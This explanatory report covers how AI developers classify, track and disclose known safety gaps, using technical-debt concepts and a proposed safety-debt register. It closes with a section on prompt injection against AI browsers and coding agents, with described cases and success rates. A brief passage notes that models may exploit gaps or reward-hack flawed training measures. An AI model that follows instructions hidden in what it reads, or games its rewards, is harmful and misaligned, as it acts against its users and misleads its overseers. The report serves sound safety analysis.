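# Known safety gaps in released AI systems: how developers classify, accept and disclose them

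## Technical debt, safety debt and the four kinds of shortcut

A known safety gap is a shortfall in a system's safety that its developer knows about while people are using the system. Suppose a patient user can talk a chatbot into giving instructions that its developer meant it to refuse. If the developer knows this and keeps the chatbot online, the gap is known. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies do release systems with known gaps, some of which nobody knows how to fix. A developer takes a shortcut when it releases such a system, or keeps it in service, without closing the gap first.

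Developers deserve more blame for some shortcuts than for others. One developer may have spent weeks weighing a gap that another never noticed. Software engineers have argued for decades about much the same difference in coding shortcuts, and the vocabulary for sorting safety shortcuts comes largely from them.

### Debt as a metaphor for unfinished code

Technical debt is the future work a software team takes on by choosing a quicker, poorer solution now. Ward Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison with debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a conference report on a program for managing cash investments. He wrote that shipping first-time code is like going into debt. A little debt speeds development, provided the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute programmers spend on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough interest can bring an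 engineering organisation to a standstill.

In *Technical Debt* (2019), the software author Martin Fowler gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to a tidy program but six to add to a confused one. The two extra days are the interest, and the principal is the five days it would take to tidy the program. Tidying first would take longer for a single feature (nine days against six) but would save a day over three similar features (17 against 18). Fowler doubts that teams can calculate this very accurately, since nobody can measure programmers' productivity well. He also notes that the metaphor is imperfect, because a bank charges interest as time passes, whereas bad code slows a team only when someone has to work on it. A team can therefore leave messy code alone if it is stable.

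Cunningham's original idea was narrower than the one that spread. In a 2009 video, transcribed on a programmers' wiki as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he complained that bloggers had taken him to mean writing code badly now and doing a good job later. He had meant releasing software while the team only partly understood the problem, then reworking it as the team learned, which only works if the code is clean enough to rework.

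### Fowler's quadrant

The complaint was part of a wider argument that year about whether sloppy code should be called debt. In *A Mess is not a Technical Debt*, the programmer Robert Martin, writing as Uncle Bob (2009), said it should not, because a mess comes from laziness and brings no benefit, while debt is a reasoned trade-off. For example, a team builds a website with an older technique because the schedule leaves no time for a newer one, and the business accepts a later second release in exchange for an earlier first. Martin argued that a team that takes on such debt should become more disciplined, as a household does after taking on a mortgage.

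Three weeks later Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, replied that whether a flaw counts as debt was the wrong question. He cared whether the debt metaphor helps people think and talk about the flaw, and he had found it useful for explaining inherited bad code to clients' managers. He was therefore content to call a mess a reckless debt with crippling interest. He classified debt as deliberate or inadvertent, depending on whether the team knows it is taking it on, and as prudent or reckless, depending on how much care the team takes. Steve McConnell, another software author, used only the first distinction, splitting debt into intentional and unintentional; InfoQ's *Dissecting Technical Debt* presents the two schemes side by side. Fowler's two distinctions together give four kinds of debt, and he gave an example of each.

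| | Reckless | Prudent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | The team knows good design but goes "quick and dirty" because it thinks it cannot afford the time. | The team weighs the value of an earlier release against the cost of later repair, and ships. |
| **Inadvertent** | The team does not know good design practice and has no idea how much it owes. | A skilled team delivers clean, useful software, then realises what the design should have been. |

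Prudent-inadvertent debt sounds like a contradiction, and Fowler admitted that he could think of no financial loan like it. His example came from a colleague who had just finished a project. The client was happy and the code was clean, but the colleague was dissatisfied because the team now understood what it should have built. Fowler thinks even excellent teams can't avoid this, because programmers learn about a problem by programming, and it can take a year of work on a system before anyone sees the best design for it. Once the team sees that design, it recognizes the debt and faces the usual choice between paying interest and paying off the principal.

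The next day Uncle Bob (2009) accepted nearly all of this but objected to Fowler's caption for the deliberate-prudent cell, which he took as his title, *We must ship now and deal with consequences*. He argued that teams in the reckless cell believe they are in the prudent one and tell themselves things like this. He proposed testing a debt by asking whether it increases your net worth and whether you can make the payments. People tend to check the first and forget the second. His own example of a debt that passed was a feature he had built with an outdated technique but isolated from the rest of the program. Users ignored it, so he planned to settle the debt by deleting the feature.

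One reader objected that refusing debt is imprudent when a large opportunity will not last. 18F, a digital team in the US government, similarly held that releasing early with known limitations is reasonable to catch a market or meet a legal deadline, as long as staff are in place to deal with the limitations afterwards. This condition is useful because an outsider can check whether the developer assigned people to the repair.

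### From maintenance to safety

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), extended the metaphor from programs written line by line to machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data. They warned that quick wins bring heavy maintenance costs later, and they attributed much of the problem to entanglement. A model weighs many inputs together, so a change in one can shift the weight of all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they apply it to training settings and data selection as well. Patches make the problem worse, because if engineers train a second model to correct the first, and a third to correct the second, they can reach a point where improving any one part degrades the whole. Live systems may also influence the data they later learn from, which makes their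 behaviour hard to predict before release.

That paper is about maintenance and draws on Google's experience rather than measurement, but its argument also applies to safety. If everything is entangled, a developer that trains away one unsafe behaviour may disturb another, and has to retest well beyond the part it meant to fix. Careful teams will also release systems with gaps that nobody has found, so many gaps should fall in the prudent-inadvertent cell. The harm can also be sudden. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, whose trading system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

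Later researchers have mostly extended the catalogue. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and sorted their findings into 31 types of debt, which they connect to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. These figures count categories in the literature and don't measure how often any type of debt leads to an injury.

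The term safety debt has a more practical origin, in a 2018 project at the University of Notre Dame. In *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser describe Dronology, a system for flying several small drones at once in emergencies such as river rescues. They define safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that let a team put out a working release before it meets its safety requirements. Dronology was meant to control up to 50 drones, all at least three metres apart, but the code for flying many drones was ready long before the team had collision avoidance it trusted. Each work cycle ended with a "safety gateway", led by a "safety master" who had the final say on whether the current version was safe enough to release. To pass it and continue field tests, the team temporarily banned overlapping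 flight routes, which reduced the risk of collisions while the drones still lacked reliable collision avoidance.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser found another gap when a drone crashed. An operator took over manual control with her throttle fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The natural remedy was to make the drone hover during the handover, but that conflicted with an existing requirement that the operator have control immediately. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser considered training, checklists, audible warnings and software interlocks, and conceded that none was perfect. In the meantime they relied on training operators to check the switch. They recorded that stopgap in the project's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

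This report covers one project and was written by the people who ran it, who do not claim that it generalises. They define safety debt as the result of prioritisation decisions, which are deliberate, so the throttle hazard became safety debt only after the crash, once the team knew about it and put off the full repair. A broader definition also includes gaps that nobody chose. It defines safety debt as the work needed to close the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety measures and those its safety claims require. A safety claim is a statement, written or assumed, of what must hold for a release to be acceptable.

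In either sense, "debt" is a slightly misleading word for a safety gap. In Cunningham's metaphor, the team that wrote the bad code is the one that later loses time to it. With a safety gap, the developer gets the early release and somebody else may get hurt. That person could be a customer or a third party, meaning someone the system can harm even though they didn't build, buy or use it. Fowler's advice to leave stable code alone doesn't apply either, because a safety gap can do damage whenever people use the system, even if no programmer touches that part again.

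### Four questions about a release

To use the quadrant on a real release, an outsider needs facts about what the developer knew and did. Four questions bring out most of them:

1. What did the developer know at release, and what record shows it?
2. Did a fix exist?
3. What limited the exposure?
4. Who bore it, and did anyone tell them?

A gap is deliberate if the developer knew about it at launch and inadvertent if not. Uncle Bob's point about self-deception is the reason to ask for a record of what the developer knew. Test results or meeting minutes from before the launch are better evidence than an explanation given after something has gone wrong. A missing record is weak evidence either way, since the developer may not have known about the gap or may not have written it down.

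The other answers help show whether the decision was prudent. If a fix existed, the developer traded safety for time or money, and one can ask how much of either the fix would have taken. If none existed, a short delay would have changed nothing, and the developer had to choose between releasing with limits and not releasing. Exposure is the probability that a gap causes harm while it stays open, multiplied by the size of the harm. A developer can lower it without closing the gap, for example by capping the number of users or switching off a feature, much as the drone team did with its rule about routes. It also matters who bore the exposure, because a user who knows about a gap can take care or go elsewhere, while a third party often can do neither. A notice inside the product therefore does little for third parties. This section uses "reckless" in its everyday sense, and courts have their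 own test for it.

Much of the evidence comes from a few standard documents and procedures. A system card, also called a model card, is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. A risk register is an internal list of known risks, each with an owner, a decision and a review date. A version for safety debt has been proposed. A release gate is a required decision point where someone can stop a system from moving to wider use, and the Dronology gateway is a small example. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place, and someone has to accept or refuse it.

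### One chatbot in four cells

An invented case shows how much depends on the developer's knowledge and care. A company offers a chatbot in Amharic without having tested its safety in that language. When users ask about large doses of medicine, the chatbot refers them to a pharmacist in English but sometimes names a dangerous dose in Amharic. Every version of the case that follows has this same gap.

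In the deliberate and reckless version, the manager has read a note saying that the safety tests covered only English. An advertising campaign starts on Monday, and she approves the launch for everyone, with no limits and no warning. Nobody has the job of running the missing tests.

If the same manager gets the same note but acts carefully, the launch is deliberate and prudent. She caps the service at 2,000 conversations a month, tells users on the opening screen that the company has not tested the chatbot's safety in Amharic, and pays two Amharic speakers to read a sample of the conversations. The risk register names an engineer who must finish the tests by a set date or withdraw the language. If the chatbot names a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 conversations, an open launch with 200,000 conversations a month would produce about 20 such answers a month, and the capped launch would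 produce about one every five months. Even one such answer could kill somebody, so a named person has to accept the residual risk.

In the inadvertent and reckless version, there is no note. The company keeps no list of the languages it has tested, and Amharic is on the menu because an engineer copied the menu from another product. Nobody knew about the gap because nobody checked. It matters that this cell counts against the developer, because if only known gaps did, a company could best protect its reputation by running fewer tests.

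In the inadvertent and prudent version, the company commissions safety tests in every language it offers and has an outside reviewer check a sample of the results. But the contractor has run the "Amharic" tests in Tigrinya, a different language in the same script, and by bad luck the reviewer's sample includes none of the mislabelled files. The company launches in good faith, on evidence that a sensible person would have accepted.

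Three months later the contractor notices the mistake and tells the company. If the company switches Amharic off that afternoon, it has taken no shortcut. If it leaves the language on while it orders new tests, the gap becomes deliberate, even though the software hasn't changed, and whether it is also reckless depends on what the company does next. A cap and a warning on the opening screen would count in its favour. Letting the dosage answers continue until the next quarterly update would be hard to call prudent.

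## A proposed register for safety debt

Once the company in that example learns about its Amharic problem, someone has to record it, decide what to do about it and check later that the work was done. A large developer may have many such gaps at once. In *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026), Wallich and Douglas propose a register to track them.

The paper uses "safety debt" broadly, to mean the cost of closing all the gaps between a system's current safety approach and the one it needs. It argues that this debt is growing rapidly in frontier systems, the most capable ones. It also argues that engineers racing for near-term capabilities often choose safety measures that won't scale to more advanced and less transparent models. As a position paper, it argues for a practice but doesn't report results from using it. Nobody appears to have published a field trial.

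### Principal, interest and exposure

The principal of a safety gap is the work needed to fix it, including any research and retesting, and the interest is the extra work that delay adds. In a hypothetical case, a faulty filter would take two weeks to replace, but the developer waits six months. In that time, three other teams build products on the filter, and each product now needs a week of retesting. The principal is two weeks and the interest is three weeks.

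Exposure, the harm that could result from leaving a gap open, is separate from the effort needed to close it, and the developer may never bear that harm. A gap can be easy to close and dangerous to leave open, or hard to close and fairly harmless, so a developer that looked only at repair effort would often work on the wrong gaps.

Wallich and Douglas argue that safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt, partly because a system's capabilities and surroundings change unpredictably, so a safety measure can become inadequate without anyone changing it. Test results go out of date for the same reason. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from Oxford, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its later users will have. OpenAI, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*,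 treats one-off capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

Closing some gaps also requires new scientific discoveries. A team can usually estimate roughly how long it will take to rewrite bad code, but not how long it will take to make a discovery. For example, researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Ziosi and colleagues report that although existing methods suppress it in most situations, hostile users can easily bring it back with prompts or further training.

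The harm falls largely on third parties, which gives the developer less reason to make repairs. Attackers also search for weak safeguards and may tell others how to beat them. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Wallich and Douglas write that AI systems may also exploit gaps themselves. A mild version happens in training, when a model learns to score well by exploiting a flawed measure of success.

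Some of these problems also affect ordinary software. Its makers have dealt with attackers for decades, and a leaky customer database also harms people who had no say in its design. The difficulty more distinctive to AI is that the requirements keep changing while some of the fixes don't exist yet. A developer in that position can't say how much work remains or when it could finish it.

### The debt card

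Each entry in the register is a "debt card", which connects a safety claim to the evidence for it and to a decision by the organisation. The claim has to be specific enough that someone could show it to be false. "The assistant is safe" is too vague, but a tester can check "the assistant does not send one customer's records to another" by trying to make the assistant do so.

The evidence consists of the tests and arguments behind the claim. Wallich and Douglas want developers to assess in advance how this evidence will degrade, so a useful card also lists the events that would invalidate the evidence, such as a new model version or a new language. Ziosi and colleagues recommend similar details for any risk register: the scope and assumptions under which staff identified a risk, the method they used, and a history of changes.

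OpenAI has a similar procedure. When it judges a model's residual risk acceptable, it documents the justification, including foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. But its framework covers only "systemic" risks, meaning severe harms such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. A debt card could also cover problems that probably fall outside this framework, such as a chatbot that occasionally names a dangerous dose of medicine.

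If the evidence doesn't support the claim, there is a gap, and the developer has to choose among the four decisions Wallich and Douglas allow. It can fix the gap now. It can constrain the system, for example by removing a feature or limiting who may use it. It can invest in discovery, which means funding research when nobody knows how large the gap is or how to close it. Or it can accept the gap temporarily. A team may well combine these, for example by constraining the system while researching a fix.

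Some constraints are stronger than others. Ziosi and colleagues describe a ranking from established safety standards that puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because people may not follow it. By that ranking, removing an agent's access to a bank account is a better constraint than telling users to check its payments.

To judge whether it can live with a gap for a while, a developer can apply the paper's containment test. Harm is containable if

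**time to harm > time to detect + time to mitigate**

In other words, staff must be able to notice the problem and stop it before it does damage.

### From a chatbot to an agent

Wallich and Douglas use the example of a chatbot that becomes an agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text. The details and numbers in the following version are invented.

An online shop uses a chatbot to read customers' messages and draft refunds, which a clerk pays out 24 hours later. The chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads in order to change what the system does. In tests, 2% of such attacks made the chatbot draft a false refund. An automatic scan flags a false draft within four hours, and staff need another two hours to cancel it. The harm is containable because these six hours end before the clerk pays the refund, so the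 shop accepts the gap for three months while it looks for a better defence.

The shop then lets the same model pay the refunds itself. Attacks still succeed 2% of the time, but the money now leaves within ten seconds. The test result on the card is still accurate, but it no longer supports the decision.

| Card entry | Chatbot that drafts refunds | Agent that pays refunds |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety claim** | Hidden instructions do not cause the shop to pay a false refund. | The same. |
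| **Evidence** | 2% of test attacks produce a false draft, and staff can cancel it. | 2% of test attacks produce a false payment, and nobody can cancel it. |
| **Evidence expires if** | The model gains the power to pay. | The model changes, or gains another power. |
| **Time to harm** | 24 hours | 10 seconds |
| **Time to detect and mitigate** | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| **Decision** | Accept for three months. | Constrain. |

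If attackers send 1,000 malicious messages a month and the average false refund is $80, the agent will pay about 20 false refunds a month, or $1,600. The shop might decide it can afford this, since the money is its own. The risk would be harder to justify if the agent could also email customers' files, because about 20 people a month might then lose privacy that the shop could not restore.

One remedy is to hold every refund for eight hours, which makes the harm containable again but slows service. But a team that uses typical times in the test can wrongly conclude that the harm is containable. If one scan in ten takes 12 hours instead of four, staff need 14 hours in those cases, and the money will already have gone.

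The test cannot reassure a developer that learns about problems only from complaints, because by then the harm has happened. Slow harm is also difficult to manage. A chatbot that gradually worsens a user's state of mind may take months to do serious damage, but staff who review one conversation at a time may never notice. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers evaluate many safeguards on short interactions, although the most severe risks build up gradually. They also point out that monitoring mainly helps with detection and escalation, so its value depends on whether an alarm reliably leads to timely action. A developer should therefore rehearse the shutdown before it writes a mitigation time on the card.

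### Who carries the exposure

A developer has less incentive to fix a safety gap that endangers other people than a shop has to fix an agent that loses the shop money, even if the developer has measured the danger correctly.

In another invented case, a developer could close a gap before release, but the delay would cost it $3 million in lost sales. If it leaves the gap open, there is a 1% chance of $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so society would be better off if the developer waited. But only $50 million of the billion would fall on the developer, through lost customers and emergency repairs. Its own expected loss is $500,000, so releasing early leaves it $2.5 million better off on average.

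A developer that counts only its own losses will repair a gap if doing so costs less than the expected harm to itself. For society as a whole, the repair is worth making whenever it costs less than the expected harm to everyone, so gaps with repair costs between those two amounts will stay open. Voluntary tracking therefore leads to too little repair, because a developer can learn from a register that its release creates $10 million of expected harm and still have no financial reason to care about the part that other people bear.

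Casey Fiesler, who teaches and researches technology ethics, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay on Technical.ly. She says developers build up "ethical debt" when they fail to consider possible harms to society, and that the people who incur this debt are rarely the ones who suffer the consequences. She cites an internal email, reported by the New York Times, in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

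Ethical debt includes harms that a developer never thought about, and a register of known gaps would miss those. Fiesler proposes teaching technologists to imagine what could go wrong. In one of her exercises, named after the television series *Black Mirror*, students invent bad consequences of technologies such as self-driving cars and discuss how to avoid them. A developer could use sessions like this to find claims it has never tested and write cards for them.

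Investors do punish some failures. Fiesler recalls that Google's share price fell after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in the company's own demonstration. But that mistake was public and easy to check. Investors are much less likely to notice a biased system that treats a few people unfairly each day, and those people may not know they were treated unfairly.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would strengthen their incentives, but not always by enough. The economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, in which a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a court would order the developer in the example to pay the full $1 billion, but the developer owns only $200 million. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $2 million, still less than the $3 million cost of delay.

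An article in Lawfare argues that this problem, along with competition and slow regulation, helps explain why frontier AI firms underinvest in safety. The problem shouldn't much affect a rich developer with a minor gap. It matters most when the possible harm would cost more than the company could pay.

Competition can also change how a developer measures risk. According to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the safety frameworks of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. If a rival's chatbot already gives a dangerous answer, a second chatbot that gives the same answer may add little risk. That can be a reasonable argument for one release, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise undetected when developers keep shifting the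 baseline. A debt card should therefore state the exposure itself as well as any comparison with a rival.

### Would a register work?

"Debt" may be the wrong word for a gap that nobody knows how to close. Borrowers normally know how much they owe, but a repair that depends on a scientific discovery might take a month of work or might not exist at all. Adding such a gap to the other entries would produce a meaningless total. Wallich and Douglas accept that closing some gaps means solving open scientific problems, and they address this through the decision to invest in discovery. They also claim that their framework treats uncertainty better than existing approaches do.

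A developer can still manage a gap it doesn't know how to repair by writing "unknown" under repair cost and ranking the gap by its exposure. But calling the gap a debt suggests that it will be repaired one day, and for some gaps there is no sign of that. The developer can then constrain the system, withdraw it, or accept the risk indefinitely. The card doesn't list indefinite acceptance among its four decisions, but a developer that renews a "temporary" acceptance every quarter for years has chosen it anyway. A limit on renewals, or a rule that each renewal needs approval from someone more senior, would make this harder to do by accident.

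Another worry is that staff will fill in the cards and release the system regardless. Ziosi and colleagues write that documentation does not reduce risk directly, and cite research in which only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to an observable response. Wallich and Douglas try to avoid this by linking every gap to a decision. They also expect the register to help by adding up the risk from individual gaps. Suppose ten gaps each have a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a given month. A manager who looks at them one at a time may accept them all, but if the gaps are independent, the chance of at least one serious incident that month is nearly 10%.

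This responds to a weakness in developers' safety frameworks, which, according to Ziosi and colleagues, tend to judge risks individually and often don't explain how to combine them. But adding them up is harder than in the example, because one attack may exploit several gaps at once, and there is no common unit for the harm from a stolen file and from a dangerous medical answer. A precise-looking total could be worse than a list. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release when the list gets too long, as the safety master had in the drone project.

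A developer could test fairly cheaply whether a register would change real decisions. It could keep debt cards for half of its product teams for a year, then compare how often the two groups delayed or restricted a release and how long their known gaps stayed open. Without such a study, the case for the register rests on reasoning and on the usefulness of similar records elsewhere.

The most serious objection to the register is that the developer grades itself. It writes the claims, chooses the evidence and decides whether a gap is tolerable. It can keep a gap off the register by weakening the claim or not running the test. A written list of known gaps could also help someone who sues the company, so managers may prefer to keep the list short. Developers also miss some gaps that outsiders find. Fiesler notes that external researchers found the racial bias in widely used facial analysis systems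 and in a medical algorithm applied to around 200 million Americans.

Wallich and Douglas present the register as a complement to existing governance approaches, which leaves room for outside checks, though these can also be weak. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits that people called external although the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They add that auditors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. An independent auditor with access to the register would at least start from the developer's own list of weak points, and could check it against the test records for omissions. This works only if the developer can't edit the list before handing it over, which is a good reason to keep old versions.

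### What developers record today

Outsiders know very little about the registers that AI developers keep. Ziosi and colleagues call it common practice in risk management to record identified risks in a register, but they exclude recording and reporting from their review, so they don't count how many AI developers do it. They cite researchers who suggest that developers may largely lack governance mechanisms for internal deployment, where staff use a new model before the public does. A register that opens only at public release would not cover that period.

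Published safety frameworks offer some indirect evidence. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gives scores for five developers as of July 2025. Three of the criteria are relevant to a debt register.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined owner for every key risk** | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
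| **Protocol for go/no-go decisions** | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| **Escalation procedure for incidents** | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |

The percentages appear to follow the scale of SaferAI, a French nonprofit whose ratings Semafor covered that month in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). On this scale, 0% means a company's framework doesn't mention the principle, so Google DeepMind may have had risk owners whom its framework left out. A high score also doesn't mean a company is careful overall. xAI did best on risk owners, but a year later Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade. By then companies had published fuller frameworks, but some still lacked independent audits or clear decision authority.

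The frameworks also leave out the detail that a debt card would contain. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that Anthropic's published policy does not give its specific methods, lists of risk scenarios or complete risk models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's threat models, according to the same document, but an outsider can't tell from this what the group approved. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a full list of open gaps would help attackers. Developers could still publish how many cards are open, how old they are and how many have passed their review date.

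There is slightly more evidence about AI teams in general. In their July 2026 review, Tukur and colleagues summarise a 2024 survey by Recupito and colleagues, which gathered 53 responses from practitioners and found that they mostly handled AI technical debt manually and ad hoc. The survey concerned code and architecture, so it provides little evidence about safety records at frontier companies.

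Tukur and colleagues offer 34 guidelines for preventing, detecting and reducing debt, 8 on safety and 26 on security. Some would apply directly to the containment test. Continuous monitoring of a system's behaviour could shorten the time to detect a problem, and a way to switch control from the AI to a person could shorten the time to mitigate it. For high-risk applications, they also recommend formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets its specification. They compiled the guidelines from published studies, so a developer that adopts one would still need its own evidence that the guideline works, and a date to recheck it.

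## Prompt injection in AI browsers and agents

The online shop in the previous section was invented, but real developers face the same problem. Prompt injection is probably the clearest case of a safety gap that developers admit to, can't close and ship with anyway. It matters most in AI browsers, which read web pages and act on them for the user, and in coding agents, which read files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

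### Why an agent that reads the web is exposed

Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data. An email program displays the sentence "forward this to everyone" without acting on it. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the email in one stream, and what it does next depends on all of them. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a stranger's, but this training creates a strong tendency, not a guarantee, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

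OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such failure. OpenAI had built an automated attacker to test the agent in Atlas, its AI browser, and the attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

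Prompt injection could at worst make a chatbot without tools give a strange answer. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls these attacks especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions. Browser agents can often do both, because they work in a browser where the user is already logged in to an email account or a bank.

AI browsers also weaken the "same-origin policy", which browsers have enforced since 1995 to stop one website from reading another's data. An agent that can open both sites can carry data between them. University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent expose data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Brave, a browser maker, had already called the problem "a systemic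 challenge" for AI browsers in research quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

### What three developers said

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google document or a clipboard link could redirect the agent (Fortune, 2025). That December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI added in the same post that it had been building defences against such attacks long before it released the browser. It therefore knew about the problem at launch, which makes the release deliberate in the quadrant's sense.

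OpenAI's defence of Atlas depends on finding attacks before criminals do. Its automated attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by rewarding successful attacks. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning, and revises the draft. Outsiders have less to work with because they can't see that reasoning. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and sends users the update. OpenAI reported "early promise" but did not say how often attacks on Atlas succeeded. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX still bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas.

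Anthropic published prompt injection success rates for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome. The extension began as a limited research preview, and in a later internal test, the preview's configuration let through 10.7% of attacks. The simulated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could combine techniques that were known to work. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better safeguards, the rate fell to 1.4%. Anthropic said these improvements had informed its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers. It also said that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

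In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a coding agent built on code licensed from another product, Windsurf. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025, and he found many of the same problems in Antigravity. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes five vulnerabilities in the agent. By default, the AI decided for itself whether a command was safe to run on the programmer's computer. It also never asked for approval before using outside tools the programmer had connected.

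Google began to list known issues publicly after researchers started reporting them. The list included data theft and the running of an attacker's code, both through prompt injection. Willison explains that researchers therefore could not claim a reward for reporting either, though Google said it was working on fixes. It is reasonable not to pay repeatedly for the same report. Google published the list after the launch, so it isn't evidence that anyone there had considered these gaps beforehand. Rehberger guessed that the launch had surprised the company's security team. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* criticised Google for relying on a disclaimer.

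Google did fix some flaws. The security firm Pillar Security found one that could be exploited even in Antigravity's Secure Mode, the setting a cautious user would choose. According to CyberScoop, the firm reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a reward.

### What a low attack rate means

By the summer of 2026 the published rates were much lower. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each, using attacks written by professional testers. It tested the models with and without "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards, in which one layer inspects what the agent reads and another blocks dangerous actions. The results below are for models using extended thinking, which reason at length before they act.

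| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Environments breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

A test with no failures in 129 environments is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar environments, and a real attacker can look for different ones. The zeros therefore don't confirm The Decoder's hopeful headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic also excluded the setup in which the layer that inspects incoming text is on but auto mode is off. Users of Claude Cowork, one of the products with browser access, always have that layer but may not have auto mode on, and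 those without it can't tell their risk from the table.

Anthropic's figures could also overstate the danger, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how a target has set up its agent, and they risk detection if they keep trying. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

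OpenAI reported similar progress when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its internal tests with hostile third-party text, the model's success rate in resisting attacks, averaged per query, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also used 1,810 attacks from competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker's estimated chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

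Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, also on Gray Swan attacks, but it used a different set of 1,130 attacks. Sol scored 20.0% on that set and 27.0% on the other, so the Opus 5 and Astra results aren't directly comparable.

A failure rate of 0.21% sounds negligible, but an attacker can send many messages cheaply. If 1,000 attacks each had a 0.21% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

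**1 − 0.9979^1,000 ≈ 88%**

On average about two of the thousand would succeed. For someone whose agent can reach a bank account, one may be enough.

However, attempts are probably not independent. Some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so a failed attack suggests that the next attempt is also less likely to work. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured lower rates of 33.6% and 63%.

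The clustering is even clearer in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, at 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. All of the successes came in one scenario, where roughly 15 attempts (7.5%) worked. If each attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. A user whose tasks resemble the other 13 scenarios may face much less risk than the average, but an attacker who finds the weak scenario can concentrate on it.

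Failures may also cluster across users. Many people's agents run on the same model, and Anthropic notes that a single attack on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. A low average failure rate could therefore mean months without a theft followed by thousands in one day.

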